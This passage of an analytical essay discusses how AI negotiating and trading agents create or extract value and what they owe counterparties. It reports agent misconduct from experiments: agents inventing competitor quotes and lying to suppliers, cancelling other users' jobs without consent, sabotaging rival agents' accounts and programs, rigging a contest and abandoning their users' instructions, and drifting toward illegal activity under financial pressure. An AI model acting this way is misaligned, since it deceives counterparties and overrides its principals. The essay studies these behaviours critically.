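Such a sale can destroy value as well as transfer it. Suppose a cube costs the shop 80, an employee thinks it is worth 50, and Claudius sells it for 30. The employee gains 20 and the shop loses 50, so together they are 30 worse off. The employee gains because of a weakness in Claudius's judgement, so the employee is exploiting the agent, and the agent's principal bears the loss. Judged by customer satisfaction, the sale would have been a success.

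For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting worked better. The shop became more profitable, though the two agents were still close to agreeing to an onion futures contract, which American law forbids, when an employee stepped in.

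Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training models to be helpful made Claudius act like a friend who wants to be nice. In the simulated vending business, models from the same company invented quotes and refused refunds. These models were newer, were told to maximise profit and had no real customers, so the contrast with Claudius doesn't show which of these differences mattered. It does suggest that a developer who tests only for gullibility, or only for misconduct, will miss the other problem.

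Newer models seem harder to fool. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

### When every user has a separate agent

Outsiders can also lose when nobody is trying to profit from them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve everybody. It used 77 scenarios in four settings where users' requests competed for something limited. Researchers shared a budget for AI computing, programmers a queue for software changes before a deadline, patients a clinic's calendar, and groups a food order or a booking. The table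 shows the results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The clinic's calendar is full, so an urgent patient can get an appointment only if a routine patient loses one. The clinic's score accounts for outsiders by counting a success only if both patients end up with a booking.

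Much of the loss came from inaction and missed messages, not from agents taking more than their share. With the computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the request but often completed the order before reading it. The single agent also had an information advantage because it received every user's request directly.

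GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet the runs with such interference usually completed work of greater total value. A score that adds up everyone's gains would therefore favour interference, so an evaluator who also cares about how users are treated has to record interference separately.

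Separate agents can do much better with suitable rules. With a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent on the computing budget. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate in the clinic to 95.3%, also above the single agent's. No single fix worked everywhere, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces often have nobody who can appoint a leader or set the rules.

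Anthropic's experiments include more extreme failures. When agents managing job queues had no way to coordinate, they flooded the shared system with requests, sending 2.4 million in one run, of which the system accepted 117. In another experiment, three copies of a model, unaware of one another, each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. They assumed sabotage and retaliated by locking accounts and running scripts that killed one another's programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while older models mostly ended the conflict by force or not at all.

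When agents settle a conflict between themselves, the settlement can still harm their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions, although those users had never agreed to the contest.

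### What to record besides profit

To find out what a trading agent adds, an evaluator can run the same simulated market twice, once with the agent and once with a reference agent in its place, and add up

change in total value = change in the agent's profit + change in counterparties' gains + change in outsiders' gains.

If the agent is one of the two sellers who raise the price from 65 to 85, each seller's profit rises by 30 and the buyers' gains fall by 110. The evaluator has to include buyers who no longer buy, because a record of completed sales would leave them out. In a real market nobody knows what those buyers would have gained, but prices, costs and the number of sales give some indication. If the price rises and sales fall while costs stay the same, the sellers may be colluding, whether or not they have exchanged messages.

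Separating the sources of profit takes further tests. Delaying the agent's orders by a tenth of a second would show how much of its profit depends on speed. An evaluator could look for spoofing by checking whether the agent tends to cancel large orders right after trading in the opposite direction. For profits from information, the evaluator could measure how much sooner the price became accurate because of the agent, and check whether that was soon enough to change anybody's decision.

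A record of conduct should cover lies, agreements with competitors, refunds owed but refused, and goods kept without payment. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) already separates how well its real vending agents perform from misbehaviour such as deceiving or scamming customers. For each agreement, the evaluator should note who would benefit if the agent kept it, so that breaking a cartel agreement doesn't count the same as cheating a supplier. The evaluator should also record what the agent gave away, since an agent like Claudius can be honest and still fail its principal.

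Profit can be a poor measure even of business skill. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each ran five real businesses for 77 hours, starting with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Another model's business, Rescheck Desk, lost $134 but made four sales. Those customers presumably valued what they bought at more than they paid, a benefit the ranking doesn't measure. The period was also too short to show whether early losses would have led to later profits.

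Losses may change how an agent behaves. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated companies run by agents. Many of the companies went bankrupt, and the study found that pressure to recover the money could change which tools the agents chose, sometimes towards illegal activity. An evaluator who watches an agent only while its business is profitable would miss this, so the test should include a supplier's failure or a sudden fall in demand.

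## What a negotiating agent owes the other side

A developer who knows where an agent's profits come from still has to decide which of them to encourage. The agent works for its principal, so it isn't obvious that the agent owes the counterparty anything beyond obeying the law.

### The case for favouring value creation

One reason to discourage exploitation is that most of what it earns is taken from someone else, and some exploitation destroys value. The extra 15 the seller earns from the misinformed buyer is the buyer's loss, and in the Edinburgh training study, buyers lost far more than the most exploitative seller gained.

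As agents spread, anybody may also find themselves on the weaker side. A firm with an excellent sales agent still buys insurance and rents offices, perhaps from firms with better agents. Suppose exploitation earns the stronger side g per deal and costs the weaker side g + c, where c is the value destroyed. Somebody who is the stronger side in a fraction q of their deals comes out ahead in a world where everyone exploits only if

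q > (g + c) / (2g + c).

If exploitation only moves money from one side to the other, the threshold is one half. If every 15 gained costs the other side 30, the threshold is two-thirds. Each deal has one stronger and one weaker side, so q averages one half, and in the second case people as a whole lose. People with the best agents may still be above the threshold, so this argument gives them no selfish reason for restraint. The argument is stronger for a developer whose model represents both buyers and sellers, because its customers as a group gain nothing when one takes money from another.

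The case also requires that developers can reduce exploitation without making agents poor representatives. Chawla and colleagues' fair reward did not detectably lower their agents' scores against people. According to a Swedish news report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), ruthless agents in Anthropic's book exchange scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to look out for everybody, while using a stronger model added six times as much. But a book exchange offers few mistakes to exploit, and restraint could put agents at a greater disadvantage in a market full of confused buyers.

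If all this is right, a developer who can raise an agent's profit in two ways should prefer the one that raises the joint surplus, and should train the agent not to profit from mistakes that a competent counterparty would not make. This also assumes that developers are responsible for foreseeable harm to people who never chose their product. An agent may still bargain hard, for example by opening high, conceding slowly and keeping its walk-away price secret, and it may take most of the surplus.

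### Which abilities to develop first

Research on cooperative AI includes a more general version of this argument, about abilities instead of rewards. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) groups the abilities that help agents cooperate into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. An agent can also use most of these abilities against a counterparty. A seller that understands a buyer may notice that early delivery would suit the buyer, or that the buyer has misread the specifications. A seller that can make binding commitments may promise a refund if the machine arrives late, or credibly refuse to sell below 99.

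Dafoe and colleagues accept that work on cooperation will also improve coercion. They hope that when everyone gets better at coercion the gains will largely cancel, as when two chess players train equally hard, whereas gains in cooperation add up. A seller that bluffs better and a buyer that sees through bluffs better may return to a price of 80. If both get better at spotting useful terms, they are more likely to find one such as early delivery. For the gains in coercion to cancel, the two sides must improve together, which didn't happen in Anthropic's second-hand market.

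Abilities that improve joint outcomes more than they help an agent mislead or threaten deserve to be developed first. The ability to prove a claim is a good candidate, unlike the ability to detect fatigue in a buyer's voice. If a seller's agent can attach a test certificate that the buyer's agent can check, honest sellers close deals sooner and liars gain nothing. But once buyers can certify their budgets, a seller may take a refusal to do so as a sign of a large budget, and buyers lose the privacy that protects their share of the gains.

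The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The social welfare requirement excludes cooperation at other people's expense, such as price fixing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the foundation, lists collusion as one of the ways that groups of agents fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

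### Loyalty to the principal

An agent that corrects the misinformed buyer costs its principal 15. A human salesperson who did this without asking might lose their job, and the principal could fairly object that it was paying the agent to act on its behalf.

Human representatives are loyal only within limits, however, and for lawyers, some of those limits are written rules. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, forbids a lawyer acting for a client to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone else. The official comment on the rule makes two large allowances. A lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, although a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. By convention, estimates of price or value and claims about what settlement a client would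 accept are ordinarily not statements of material fact.

The seller's lawyer may therefore say that the client won't accept less than 90 when the client's limit is 60, but not that the machine costs 85 to supply when it costs 60. Similarly, the association's ethics committee said in 2006 that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee while knowing that it would cost $20. Inventing a competitor's quote, as Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' simulation, breaks the same rule.

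Lawyers are allowed to bluff about their limits on the assumption that the other side expects it. Experienced lawyers do, but the mildly credulous agents in the Edinburgh study may not. Developers could safely copy the lawyers' rule only if agents on both sides learned to ignore claims about limits, and then agents would have little reason to make them.

A bigger gap is that Rule 4.1 permits silence. A lawyer who follows it may let the buyer sign at 95 without mentioning the misread specifications, so a duty not to lie does not prevent exploitation. Other rules cover some of these cases. American courts can release a party from a contract over a serious mistake that the other side knew about. In 1986 the association advised that a lawyer who notices that opposing counsel has accidentally omitted an agreed term from a contract should point it out, and need not ask the client first. Alvin Rubin,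 a federal judge, had proposed a broader duty in 1975, not to accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other party, but the profession did not adopt it. A limited duty does less harm among lawyers because the other side in a serious negotiation usually has a lawyer too.

### What AI developers ask of their models

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the company's thinking, that Anthropic was asking law firms how they pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. According to 凤凰网's summary of the story, the company is studying norms for models that negotiate for users with conflicting goals, and AI companies are considering uses such as haggling over goods, handling customer-service disputes and negotiating pay. Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check with its user,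 and how to keep it wary of other agents without making it too suspicious. Lawyers' written rules will help the company less with fair outcomes than with honesty.

Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this document to a power of attorney. It would partly answer the objection from loyalty, because a user who has agreed in advance that the agent will correct obvious mistakes has no reason to feel betrayed when it does.

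The company's published standard is already stricter than Rule 4.1. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. Their honesty standard rules out even white lies and true statements chosen to mislead, though Claude may withhold information. On a strict reading, Claude could offer the machine at 90 and decline to discuss its limit, but could not claim that 90 was the limit. It is less clear whether Claude should speak up when a buyer has misread the specifications, because correcting the mistake would be considerate but might amount to representing the buyer's interests.

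The constitution also protects the same customer differently depending on whether they shop directly or through an agent. If a store uses Claude as its sales agent, a customer who types to it directly would ordinarily be a user, and therefore one of Claude's principals. Askell and colleagues want Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing, and the store cannot override certain user protections. If the customer sends an agent instead, that agent is not a principal. Claude should be courteous to it if it is courteous too, and may treat it with suspicion if it behaves badly. The customer's money is at stake in both cases, and a customer who sends a weak agent may need the protection more.

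OpenAI starts from the intentions of the people its models serve. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values behind OpenAI's revised Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and care means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. What a negotiating agent owes the other side then depends a lot on which norms are relevant. Lawyers may bluff about price, a financial adviser often has a legal duty to put the customer first, and a bazaar trader's customers expect to haggle.

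Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that OpenAI's red lines have not changed. In the *Model Spec* (2025), they included a ban on using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. An agent that searched for confused customers and deceived thousands of them might well violate that ban, but a single overcharge would not. Mowshowitz also notes two changes to the rules on side effects. A user can now override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects, which could weaken protection for outsiders. The model must also treat side effects as real even when its task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, which would matter in simulated tests like Vending-Bench.

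Written standards describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Anthropic gives a similar warning about its constitution, and Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' test eight months after the constitution was published.

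### Rivals that show no restraint

An agent can refuse bad deals, check claims and punish cheating without ever exploiting the other side's mistakes. A developer who still fears that such an agent will lose to an unrestrained one is partly confusing restraint with softness. The accommodating buyers in the Yale tournament did badly because they conceded too fast, which restraint doesn't require.

Competition for customers is a more serious problem. Suppose a fifth of buyers expect the machine to be worth 130 and don't shop around. A seller that charges them 95 can offer informed buyers 76.25 instead of 80 and still average 20 per sale, as much as a seller that charges everyone 80. Informed buyers then have good reason to leave the honest seller, and the exploiter grows. Bargaining skill can't fix this, because the exploiter funds the discount for informed buyers with the extra money it takes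 from the others.

Restraint therefore works best when it binds everybody. A few companies supply the strongest agents, so a standard they all adopted would cover much of the market, though anyone can retrain an open model to ignore it. Regulation could reach further. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. These are duties to the client, but a minimum standard of competence would also limit exploitation, because unscrupulous agents would meet fewer weak counterparties.

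### Who decides what is fair

An agent told to be fair could aim for an equal split, the competitive price, or a discount for whichever side is poorer, and nobody has settled which is right. If the agent chooses for itself, it imposes its own view with its principal's money. OpenAI warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model risks paternalism or worse if it privately decides what people really want or what society should choose.

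A duty not to exploit leaves the agent with less to decide. The agent has to recognise that the buyer is about to pay for a feature the machine lacks, but it doesn't have to know which price between 60 and 100 is fair. People will still disagree about how much care a buyer ought to take, so a developer could begin by prohibiting conduct that few would defend, such as inventing quotes or taking advantage of an obvious clerical error, and let the bargainers decide how to divide the surplus.

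Companies still write these rules. Critics in Lawfare argue that publishing a constitution does not make it legitimate, because the document borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product over which Anthropic keeps the final say. Counterparties are in a weaker position than users, since many have no contract with the developer and never chose its model. It is also unclear who is responsible for the harm when an agent exploits somebody. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists three possibilities: the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that supplies the model and the person who wrote the instructions.

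Legislators and courts would be better placed than companies to answer these questions. But a company that trains its agents for profit alone has also chosen how they will treat other people, with no more legitimacy than a company that sets rules for them. The criticism is a reason to keep companies' rules narrow and open to challenge, but not a reason to have no rules.

### Losses as a way of learning

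People who lose money on a bad deal tend to be more careful next time. If sellers' agents corrected every mistake, buyers might stop reading specifications, and developers of weak agents would have less reason to improve them. Dafoe and colleagues also describe rivalry as a spur to improvement and as one reason competition and cooperation are hard to separate.

People can learn from a loss only if they notice it, and the Anthropic employees with weaker agents did not notice theirs. Making buyers defend themselves can also be wasteful. Suppose the seller already knows the specifications, and checking them costs a buyer 4. If sellers stay silent, every careful buyer spends 4 on information the seller could have given in one sentence.

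In a related argument, the legal scholar Anthony Kronman wrote in 1978 that the law has reason to let people withhold information they worked to find, since otherwise they would stop looking. He saw much less reason to protect knowledge they gained without effort. By that reasoning, a seller who happens to notice that a buyer has misread the specifications should say so.

The objection holds in contests like poker. But in ordinary commerce, careless buyers would still get worse deals under a rule against exploitation, because they would concede too quickly or overlook terms worth asking for. Developers can supply the rest of the pressure in simulation, where an agent can lose thousands of negotiations to a ruthless opponent before it handles anyone's money.
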